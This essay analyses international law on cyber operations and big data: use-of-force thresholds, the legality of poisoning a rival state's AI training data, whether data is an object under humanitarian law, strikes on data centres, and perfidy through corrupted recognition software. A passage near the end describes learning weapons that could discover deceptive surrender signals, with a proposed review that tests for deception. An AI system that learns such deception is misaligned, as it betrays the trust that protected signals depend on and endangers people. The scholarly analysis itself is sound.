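According to Schmitt, no state objects to applying Article 2(4) of the UN Charter to cyber operations. It is harder to decide which operations are serious enough to count as a use of force. Many governments use a "scale and effects" test, which the International Court of Justice developed in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment to identify armed attacks. Akkuş (2025), in *From Data to Destruction*, describes the Tallinn Manual's version, in which lawyers compare a cyber operation's scale and effects with those of non-cyber operations that count as a use of force. The means do not matter, so malware that wrecks a crane is treated like a bomb that wrecks it.

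The manual suggests eight factors to consider:

- how severe the consequences are, which is the central factor
- how soon they follow
- how directly the operation causes them
- how far it intrudes into the target's systems
- how easily anyone can measure the effects
- whether the operation has a military character
- how closely a state is involved
- whether international law presumes that kind of conduct to be lawful

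In the port case, the answer depends on what the cyber operation is compared with. Bombing the cranes would plainly be force, but a dockers' strike or a trade embargo could also stop them for three days. The manual excludes mere inconvenience and generally treats economic pressure as lawful, yet it accepts that some states may regard an operation that cripples an economy as force. Akkuş objects that these factors have no legal status, and that they fit cyber operations badly because the worst consequences may be indirect and arrive long after the intrusion.

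States agree about significant physical damage and injury but are less clear about functional damage, where equipment stops working without physically breaking. In Graham's account of the chapter, functional damage is equivalent to physical damage for this purpose. Schmitt is more cautious in his own summary, reporting widespread agreement only about destructive and injurious operations and saying that no more than a handful of states had directly addressed the rest. Dawn's *Cyber operations and international law* likewise attributes the view that loss of function can be force only to "some states".

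France has gone furthest, saying that an economic cyber attack could in some circumstances be an armed attack. Paul Stephan, who wrote volume 7's chapter on big data, explained in Lawfare that a state suffering an armed attack through its networks may respond with any kind of armed force, not just a cyber operation, subject to legal limits. A vague threshold lets a victim still threaten to use missiles, but the other side may not know when it has crossed that threshold.

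### Responses

The port's government might be able to take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but are allowed in order to stop another state's unlawful conduct or obtain reparation. Most states accept countermeasures in cyberspace, but they disagree on whether the victim must give notice first and whether allies may join in. The government might also plead necessity, which does not depend on another state's wrongdoing but applies only when a "grave and imminent peril" threatens an essential interest and nothing else will end the danger. Three idle days at one port would probably not meet that test.

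Armed self-defence requires an armed attack, a term the International Court of Justice reserves for the gravest uses of force. Governments agree that a cyber operation causing significant destruction or death would qualify. They have not agreed on whether an operation with very serious but non-physical effects would, although Schmitt sees a trend towards judging harm by its severity rather than its type. He also sees states moving towards accepting a right to act against an imminent cyber attack of that gravity.

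Vagueness about the law can disadvantage the victim of a cyber operation. A state may take countermeasures only if the operation against it was unlawful, so a government that denies that sovereignty is a binding rule gives up one ground for taking them.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Several of these disputes remain open in later work. Akkuş lists as unresolved whether purely economic damage can justify self-defence, though he thinks it should not. NUS CIL reports that at the April 2026 workshop in Singapore, Paul Lie, a lawyer at the country's defence ministry speaking in a personal capacity, said the applicable law was easier to identify than to interpret. He discussed attribution and due diligence as continuing problems in peacetime. States also disagree about the law that applies once war begins. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report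 for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines the consequences of states' different interpretations of "attack" and "data".

### Sabotaging a rival's AI

Volume 9 contains a harder case than the port. Corn and Jensen (2023), in *"Attacking" Big Data*, ask whether the United States could lawfully slow China's AI development by corrupting the data used to train it, which is known as data poisoning. They start from China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and from the advantage that its mass collection of data may give it. Their argument, as they summarise it in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* series, has four main premises:

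1. China's AI research is extremely unlikely to be a use of force or an imminent armed attack on the United States, so self-defence is unavailable. In most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either, which rules out countermeasures on that ground.
2. Data poisoning is unlikely to be a use of force.
3. It is a prohibited intervention only if it is coercive. That depends on the intended outcome, meaning whether the United States wants to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative.
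4. No rule of international law bans cyber sabotage as such, just as none bans espionage as such.

They conclude that "carefully crafted" operations could stay within the law. They add that they "are not advocating for such actions" and say only that international law would not rule them out as policy options.

The premise about self-defence is the most secure, because if building a powerful technology were an armed attack, almost any military research programme could justify a war. Jonathan Kwik, one of the drafters of the Lieber Institute's AI manual, told the Singapore workshop that training data could become a target before hostilities begin, raising new questions about preventive action. A government planning such an operation may well call it defensive, but under Corn and Jensen's reasoning it would not be.

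### Could corrupted data amount to force?

Ido Kilovaty's chapter, "Attacking Big Data as a Use of Force", deals directly with the second premise. Dickinson, in the opening post of the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024) series, credits Kilovaty with observing that operations against data have a growing impact because of the data's size and importance. That growing impact matters under a test based on consequences. In *Virtual Violence*, Kilovaty (2016) had already considered disruptive cyber operations as "attacks" in IHL and named the manipulation of data among their possible effects.

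Akkuş thinks attacks on big data outside armed conflict fall below the threshold, but allows for exceptions. Manipulated health data could injure patients, degraded military AI could increase casualties, and a series of smaller operations could together do as much harm as a conventional attack. These exceptions are a problem for Corn and Jensen, because a saboteur can't be sure where a system trained on bad data will end up. The delay between the corruption and the harm would count against calling the sabotage force, but a large number of deaths would count in favor, and severity is the most important factor.

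"Unlikely" is therefore a fair word for an operation that only makes a research model perform worse, but it would be too strong for one that affects hospitals or air traffic control.

Stephan offers Corn and Jensen some support on the consequences. He told UVA Law that attacks on big data should not justify armed retaliation in the way that attacks on buildings, bridges and people do. But his argument is about when a victim may respond with force, and an operation too minor to justify force can still be unlawful.

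Article 2(4) also bans threats of force. Duncan Hollis and Tsvetelina van Benthem argue in *Threatening Force in Cyberspace* (Hollis and van Benthem, 2021), a chapter of volume 9, that an intrusion made for one purpose, such as espionage, can imply a threat of later force. The access a spy needs to read data may also allow him to destroy it. They had begun the discussion earlier that year in *What Would Happen If States Started Looking at Cyber Operations...* (Hollis and van Benthem, 2021) with the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers planted a backdoor in widely used software. The breach exposed 18,000 users, they note, although public reports identified harm to only a few hundred. They did not call it a threat of force, because reports suggested that the hackers wanted only to take data.

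A threat is unlawful only if the threatened act would itself be an unlawful use of force. The threat can be implicit, and Hollis and van Benthem would judge it by objective signs such as timing, repetition and the kind of target. An intrusion into a water plant or a civilian nuclear facility deserves particular scrutiny.

This objection is weak if the poisoning stays secret and affects only research data, because the Tallinn Manual requires a threat to communicate something, and a saboteur who hopes to go unnoticed is not communicating. The objection is stronger if China finds the intruders in a network from which they could also shut down a power station. The precision Corn and Jensen describe would then have to apply to the intruders' access as well as to the data.

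### Is it coercive?

The third premise depends on how broadly lawyers define coercion. Akkuş describes it as causing a state to do something it would not otherwise do. Secret sabotage may not meet that definition, since China would not know that anyone was pressing it to change course. Corn and Jensen use a broader test that includes depriving a state of a protected prerogative, and choosing a national technology policy looks like one.

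An operation of the kind Corn and Jensen propose probably coerces nobody if it spoils one company's dataset for a month, but it also does little for American security. An operation large enough to stop China from carrying out its AI strategy would be much more useful, but also much closer to prohibited intervention. Corn and Jensen can reply that slowing a policy is different from dictating it. They admit that there is little, if any, state practice on coercive cyber interventions, and say that whether an operation is prohibited may depend on the source of the data and its value to AI development.

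### Does the lack of a ban make it lawful?

The fourth premise is true, but an act that no specific rule prohibits can still break a general one. The obvious candidate is sovereignty. Corn and Jensen cover sovereignty, countermeasures and necessity in their chapter, but in their summary they reach their conclusion without discussing whether sovereignty is a binding rule.

On the British view, corrupting data on a server in China would not breach any rule of sovereignty, so the claim that nothing else in international law bars such an operation would stand. On the French view, the operation would probably violate Chinese sovereignty if it had effects in China, however carefully it was designed. Under the African Union's position, breaking into the server would itself be unlawful, even if no data were changed. The result is less certain under the Tallinn Manual's approach. Corrupting a government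 dataset might disrupt a governmental function, but making a private company's model perform badly may not count as damage. The claim that nothing else in international law bars the operation is therefore much more contestable than the point about self-defence.

Corn and Jensen's historical examples do not settle the matter either. They describe sabotage as a familiar tool of peacetime statecraft and cite the Black Tom explosion of 1916, in which German sabotage destroyed two million tons of war materials in New York harbour before the United States entered the First World War. An explosion on that scale would almost certainly be a use of force under the Charter. Corn and Jensen also mention software that the United States supplied to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s, which they say eventually led to a pipeline disaster. By Schmitt's reasoning, the fact that states secretly commit sabotage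 does little to show that they think it lawful.

Samuel White of NUS CIL is more doubtful than Corn and Jensen about how much the existing rules cover. White told the Singapore workshop that poisoned data could lead an autonomous system to misidentify its targets. He said the rules on sovereignty, intervention and the use of force give only partial guidance on such poisoning in peacetime. He looked to the Martens Clause for help with emerging military technology, but that clause belongs to the law of war, so it is an uncertain basis for restricting what states do before a war starts.

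State practice might produce a more specific rule. According to Graham, Stephan suggests in volume 7 that the big data powers may come to accept probing each other's databases but not poisoning them, and that outsiders could detect such a norm partly by observing when states pass up chances to do damage. If the United States took the opportunity Corn and Jensen describe, and China found out, that norm would be less likely to form, and China could apply the same legal argument to American companies' training data.

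## Data as a target and as a responsibility in armed conflict

In the hypothetical from Laura Dickinson's introduction to Dickinson and Berg, Ukrainian officials consider wiping a Russian company's server that supplies data to weapons and also holds civilian data. International humanitarian law applies because the two countries are at war, and on any reading of it the officials may target the weapons data. It is harder to say whether they must take the loss of the civilian data into account.

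The answer depends partly on what the civilian data is, which Dickinson doesn't specify. Suppose the server also runs a clinic's prescription system and stores several thousand families' photographs.

### Is data an object?

Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. In the commentary to Rule 100, most of the manual's experts concluded that data is not an object because objects are "visible and tangible", as quoted in *Military objectives* by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Denmark and Chile agree, according to the CCDCOE's *Cyber operations against computer data*. Supporters of this reading rely heavily on what the drafters of the treaty definition would have meant by "object".

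On that reading, the officials may wipe the photographs without weighing the loss. They have to be more careful with the prescription system. If they expect patients to be harmed because doctors can't see which drugs each patient takes, those expected injuries make the operation an attack, whatever the legal status of data.

Some states go further and treat loss of function as damage, even if no component breaks. Wiping the prescription system would then count as damage because the clinic's system would stop working, but deleting the photographs still would not, because the server runs without them. The Tallinn experts accepted a limited version of this view, but most counted loss of function as damage only if the repair required replacing physical parts.

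France takes a broader view. Its armed forces ministry stated in 2019 that IHL applies to cyber operations intended to damage the availability, integrity or confidentiality of data (Stephan, 2023, *Big Data and the Law of War*). If data is an object in the full sense, the families' photographs are civilian objects. The officials may not target them, must avoid deleting them where feasible, and must call off the operation if the expected civilian loss is excessive.

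Thanapat Chatinakrob proposed a middle position at the April 2026 workshop in Singapore. According to NUS CIL, he would protect data whose operational role is comparable to that of physical infrastructure, and he thinks the existing treaty definition is flexible enough to allow this. On the same panel, Mostafa Hosain argued that IHL should cover harmful cyber operations even when they cause no physical damage.

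| Reading | Weapons data | Prescription system | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data is not an object | Free to delete | Counts only if patients are likely to come to harm | Do not count |
| Loss of function is damage | Lawful target | Counts | Do not count |
| Data that works like infrastructure is an object | Lawful target | Counts | Probably do not count |
| All data is an object | Lawful target | Counts | Count |

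States do not fit the rows exactly. In a 2026 paper for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Biggio and Kastelic sort national positions into two broad groups. The restrictive group requires physical harm and generally excludes data. The expansive group accepts loss of function and also protects *essential* civilian data, which is close to Chatinakrob's position.

The best argument against the Tallinn majority's view that data is not an object comes from comparing paper and digital records. An army that burned a town's land registry would be destroying a civilian object, but if the town had scanned the registry and thrown away the paper, the majority's view would allow an army to erase the files without carrying out an attack. Treating all data as an object would be too broad, because deleting one post from a civilian's blog would become an unlawful attack. Chatinakrob's test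 avoids this problem, but it is less clear that it would protect the land registry, which is a record and does not operate anything.

Some rules still apply even on the narrowest reading. *Twenty years on* (2022) examines the IHL rules for cyber operations that are not attacks, along with the special protection of medical facilities and humanitarian organisations. That special protection could cover the clinic but not the families.

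Schmitt's volume 9 chapter on armed conflict, *Big data*, covers the wartime issues, and Dickinson credits him with analysing the legal problems in the fictional conflict that opens the book. Schmitt directed the Tallinn Manual, but he doesn't think the majority position protects civilians well enough. His *Wired Warfare 3.0* identifies the meaning of "attack" and the status of data as the two debates that will determine how much protection civilians get. It proposes that states go beyond the law as a matter of policy, sparing the data that essential civilian services need and refraining from operations that harm civilians excessively even when they are not attacks. Governments could adopt both policies more easily because they wouldn't have to concede anything about the meaning of "object", but they could also abandon them more easily for the same reason.

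### Stephan's challenge

Paul Stephan's chapter in volume 7, *Big Data and the Future Law of Armed Conflict in Cyberspace*, starts from the idea that the world's most valuable property will increasingly be in cyberspace. He asks why IHL should not apply to interference with that property if it can destabilise a country. According to Graham, Stephan thinks that applying the law would force attackers to target only data that serves military purposes, and that those who ignored the limits might be committing war crimes.

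Stephan is also dissatisfied with the French position. On his reading, France protects data once a war has begun but denies that merely disabling data can justify going to war. He accepts that the law on going to war and the law on conduct during war have different purposes, but doubts that governments will keep them separate as data grows more valuable. He somewhat overstates the contrast, since France holds that economic damage alone can sometimes make a cyber operation an armed attack.

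Stephan instead proposes a separate set of rules for cyber operations, an approach he calls "legal stove-piping". International law would continue to leave espionage unregulated. Operations with direct physical effects would count as ordinary force. If an enemy disabled a state's data, that state could respond in kind but not with weapons. Stephan expects a powerful state, probably the United States, to announce such rules and follow them until other states accept them.

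Graham admires the chapter but can't tell which law Stephan means by the law governing "retaliation", and suggests self-defence. He also rejects Stephan's suggestion that Security Council authorisation might release states from IHL. The first complaint matters more here. A right to respond is useful to a state deciding whether to fight, but Ukraine is already fighting, and its officials need to know whether the clinic counts. They can't learn that from a rule allowing Russia to delete something in return.

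In a later case close to the hypothetical, Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in 2024 in a Russian data centre with military ties, according to Millennium Post.

### When an army may attack a data centre

Ukraine could also attack the data centre with a drone. The centre is a physical object, so every targeting rule applies and the argument about data matters less. François Delerue's chapter in volume 9 is about data centres. Dickinson credits him with observing that militaries now store huge data sets in centres around the world. In her introduction, she asks whether an army may attack a centre that holds both military and civilian data, or one far from the battlefield.

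On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments. Cloud customers usually rely on one zone to take over from another, but the strikes impaired two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region at once, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel 2026). On 5 March, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers 2026).

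Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt, who are both working on the Lieber Institute's AI manual, analysed the Gulf strikes in *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, published in Just Security. Whether a data centre is a military objective depends mainly on how armed forces are using it or going to use it. The particular building has to serve the military, so Amazon's contract with the Pentagon is not enough. A centre would qualify if it stored intelligence or ran military AI, but not for keeping personnel files on park rangers.

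Past use is not enough to make a data centre a target either. The Intercept (2026) describes an Amazon centre in Indiana that helped build Claude, the language model American forces reportedly used to speed up strikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a scholar of international law, told the outlet that the centre could be a target if it were currently training a model used in military operations. Klonowska and Schmitt likewise do not count a centre as a target if its only contribution was to train a model before the war.

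Nobody has shown publicly that any military used the Gulf centres. American rules generally require contractors to store government data in the United States or on military premises, so Klonowska and Schmitt think that if the centres had any military role, it was more likely running AI near the fighting than storing data. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, likewise accepts that such centres can be military objectives but finds no public record that these were. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military technology, told Euronews (2026) that they were very likely purely civilian and the strikes therefore unlawful. Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes.

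That last judgement is stronger than the evidence supports, because Iran may have had intelligence that it didn't publish. But the prevailing rule is that an attacker in doubt must treat an object as civilian, and Iran's own explanation weakens its case. In the version that Klonowska and Schmitt quote, state television said the purpose was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, which an army has to do before it attacks. The Intercept gives the aim as highlighting the centres' role, which would be a propaganda aim and hardly a definite military advantage.

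If the centres did serve American forces, the legal result depends on how lawyers treat a building with mixed uses. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) explains that "dual-use" is not a legal category and that an object is either a military objective or civilian. The United States and Israel hold that an entire indivisible building becomes a target, so an attacker need not count the civilian servers inside when assessing proportionality. On the American view, Iran could have destroyed every civilian server in the building without breaking the proportionality rule, provided it counted harm to the people inside and the neighbours. The International Committee of the Red Cross would require the attacker to count the servers too, and the status of the data on them affects the result only under that approach.

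Klonowska and Schmitt would also count foreseeable deaths from lost medical services, but not the inconvenience of not being able to open a banking app. In their view, a data centre can still be a target if backup copies exist elsewhere, though the backups reduce the advantage an attacker can weigh against civilian harm. An attacker who accepts the Red Cross view may also have to use a cyber operation instead of a bomb if it would achieve the same result with less damage. For Dickinson's officials, that would mean deleting the weapons data without attacking the building.

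Armies that rent civilian servers must also take feasible steps to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. Moffet and Travers argue that this requires separate military data centres. South Korea has one, and according to Klonowska and Schmitt, civilian services were unaffected when North Korea attacked it in 2017. Israel, however, says commercial clouds offer computing power it can't get from government centres. SMEX, a digital rights group, wants the law to stop treating any data centre as a lawful target. That would require new law, and it would reward an army that hid its servers among civilian ones.

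A military's data may be stored in a country outside the war. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) warns that an army might feel compelled to strike there and so widen the conflict. The paper also raises the question of whether data in a shared centre could itself be a military objective, which an enemy might then attack by destroying part of the building. Treating data as an object therefore protects a clinic's records but could also give an attacker another reason to bomb the data centre that stores them.

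### Poisoned data and perfidy

An army might do better to corrupt the enemy's data than to delete it. Mark Visger's chapter in volume 9, "Garbage In, Garbage Out", is about data poisoning. Dickinson cites his observation that forces can gain an advantage by acquiring, distorting or deleting an adversary's data. In *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Samuel White distinguishes poisoning from two other ways of defeating AI: logic attacks, which change the algorithm, and adversarial patterns, which work like camouflage on the object the system scans. White thinks IHL covers poisoning during a war fairly well. If an army reasonably expects the corrupted system to cause injury or damage, the operation may be an attack even though the harm is delayed and indirect.

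The law generally allows ruses to deceive the enemy, and the University of Birmingham's *Mistakes, Machines and Misinformation* quotes guidance that permits altering data in enemy databases. But Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, reproduced in Infosec Institute's *Jus in Cyber Bello*, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means inviting their confidence that the law protects someone or something, with intent to betray that confidence. Examples include feigning surrender or civilian status. Price (2020) points out that the protection need not come with an emblem, since civilians wear none.

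Imagine an army that poisons the software its enemy uses to recognise vehicles:

- If the software now overlooks the army's tanks, that is a ruse, much like painting them green.
- If it labels the army's troop carriers as ambulances, and the troops use this to get close and kill, the army has probably committed perfidy.
- If it labels school buses as tanks, nobody has feigned protection, but the army has led its enemy to attack civilians, which the guidance quoted by the University of Birmingham also forbids.

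In the ambulance case, Article 37 fits well if a soldier reads the label and holds fire, because the rule is about what an adversary believes. Software has no beliefs, so if an autonomous weapon holds fire by itself, a prosecutor would have to argue that deceiving the machine deceives the people who rely on it. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack* raises a related problem about responsibility. A hacker who seizes an autonomous weapon is plainly the attacker, but it is harder to say who controls a weapon that misreads a pattern on a pair of sunglasses.

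Gary Corn and Peter Pascucci discuss hidden cyber operations in volume 2, edited by Alcala and Jensen. Their chapter covers perfidy, ruses and "passive distinction", the idea that fighters must keep themselves distinguishable from civilians. Poisoned data is nearly always disguised, perhaps as an ordinary upload to a public dataset. If passive distinction applied strictly to network traffic, it would outlaw most wartime hacking. The perfidy rule is much narrower, because it applies only when falsely claiming protection is the means of killing, injuring or capturing someone.

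AI might also learn perfidy without being taught it. At the Singapore workshop, Dora Velenczei described weapons that learn by trial and error and could discover that sending a surrender signal makes the enemy stop shooting. Article 37 requires intent to betray, and nobody would have had that intent. Velenczei proposes a review before deployment that examines which signals a system can send and what its training rewards, tests it for deception, and requires human oversight wherever protected signals are involved. Such a review is more promising than trying to prove intent afterwards.

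### Lubin's duty of care for data

So far the data has belonged to the enemy. Asaf Lubin's chapter in volume 9 is about the data an army collects and keeps, much of it on civilians. The Geneva Conventions and their protocols contain no data protection code, so Lubin looks for an existing rule that could do the job and settles on the duty of constant care in Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I. In his own summary, Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of Care*, he answers five questions about it:

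1. **Does the duty bind states that never joined the protocol?** Yes. Lubin relies on the Yugoslavia tribunal's *Kupreškić* judgment and on the Red Cross study of customary law.
2. **Which activities trigger it?** All military activities connected to combat, including intelligence gathering and data management by contractors or civilian agencies. Lubin would apply a "proximity test" of how closely the work relates to fighting.
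3. **When does it apply?** Continuously, in peace as well as war.
4. **Which harms does it cover?** More than physical ones. Lubin includes invasions of privacy, loss of anonymity and limits on free expression.
5. **When does an army breach it?** When commanders fail to weigh the rights at risk, the military need and the alternatives. An occupier that collects civilians' personal data and neglects basic cybersecurity, leading to a foreseeable leak, could be in breach.

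Lubin's best example is the target bank, a collection of cards on possible targets that a military prepares before a war. A card may give a building's coordinates, its military value, sensitive sites nearby and a first estimate of proportionality. But a weapons depot can become a kindergarten, so somebody has to keep checking the cards. Lubin compares this with the European data protection rule that personal data be accurate and up to date, and asks why other principles, such as data integrity and limits on storage, should not apply too.

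In a passage from volume 9 that Lubin quotes, Schmitt calls it "an open question" whether the duty in Article 57(1) restates customary law, and adds that even if the duty covers all military operations, its meaning in concrete situations is uncertain. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the protocol, so the duty could bind them only as customary law. Lubin shares the concern about the duty's content and concedes that the drafters reached their wording through a laborious compromise, but he is firm that the duty is customary.

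Lubin's argument is strong for the target bank, where an outdated target card can lead to children being killed and the duty to verify targets leads to the same result. His extension of the duty of constant care to privacy is much weaker. He cites the word "dangers" in the parallel article on defenders and a General Assembly resolution on sparing civilians the "ravages of war", but neither phrase obviously covers a leaked phone number. His claim that the duty of constant care applies in peacetime is also hard to reconcile with the text, which covers "the conduct of military operations". Lubin himself calls the duty a "temporary gap filler".

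Lubin uses Gaza as his test case and discusses the Israeli programs known as the Alchemist, the Gospel and Depth of Wisdom. He describes them as intelligence programs that depended on years of collecting, processing and storing data. According to press reports, the Gospel proposes buildings to strike and another system, Lavender, flags people. Lubin argues that Israel's rules for managing the underlying data affect the quality of such tools, and that the duty of care should apply from the design stage, with continuous weapons reviews and human rights assessments. For a tool like the one Deeks describes, which predicts who is a fighter, this would mean checking old records before using them as training data.

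The argument also covers the handling of raw data. Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until the company cut off its access in 2025, according to Klonowska and Schmitt. Under Lubin's reading, the unit would owe the callers some care in securing and using those recordings, whether or not they led to a strike. Under Schmitt's more cautious reading, it is uncertain whether IHL requires this.

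### Can the law keep up?

Dickinson (2025), in *The Rise of Big Data and the Law of Armed Conflict*, defends legal regulation of war against the criticisms that it fails to restrain anyone, makes aggression look respectable, and can't adapt to rapid change. She thinks big data requires lawyers to justify the law again and to adjust it by filling gaps in the text, translating old rules, making policy, or building new legal paradigms.

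Scholars have proposed many adjustments of each kind. Chatinakrob translates existing rules for the digital age, Schmitt offers policies, Lubin fills a gap and Stephan wants new law, so the charge that the law can't adapt is the easiest of the three to answer. The charge that it restrains nobody is harder to answer. When Iran struck the Gulf data centres, the most important rule was the presumption that an object is civilian when in doubt, and that rule needed no translation.
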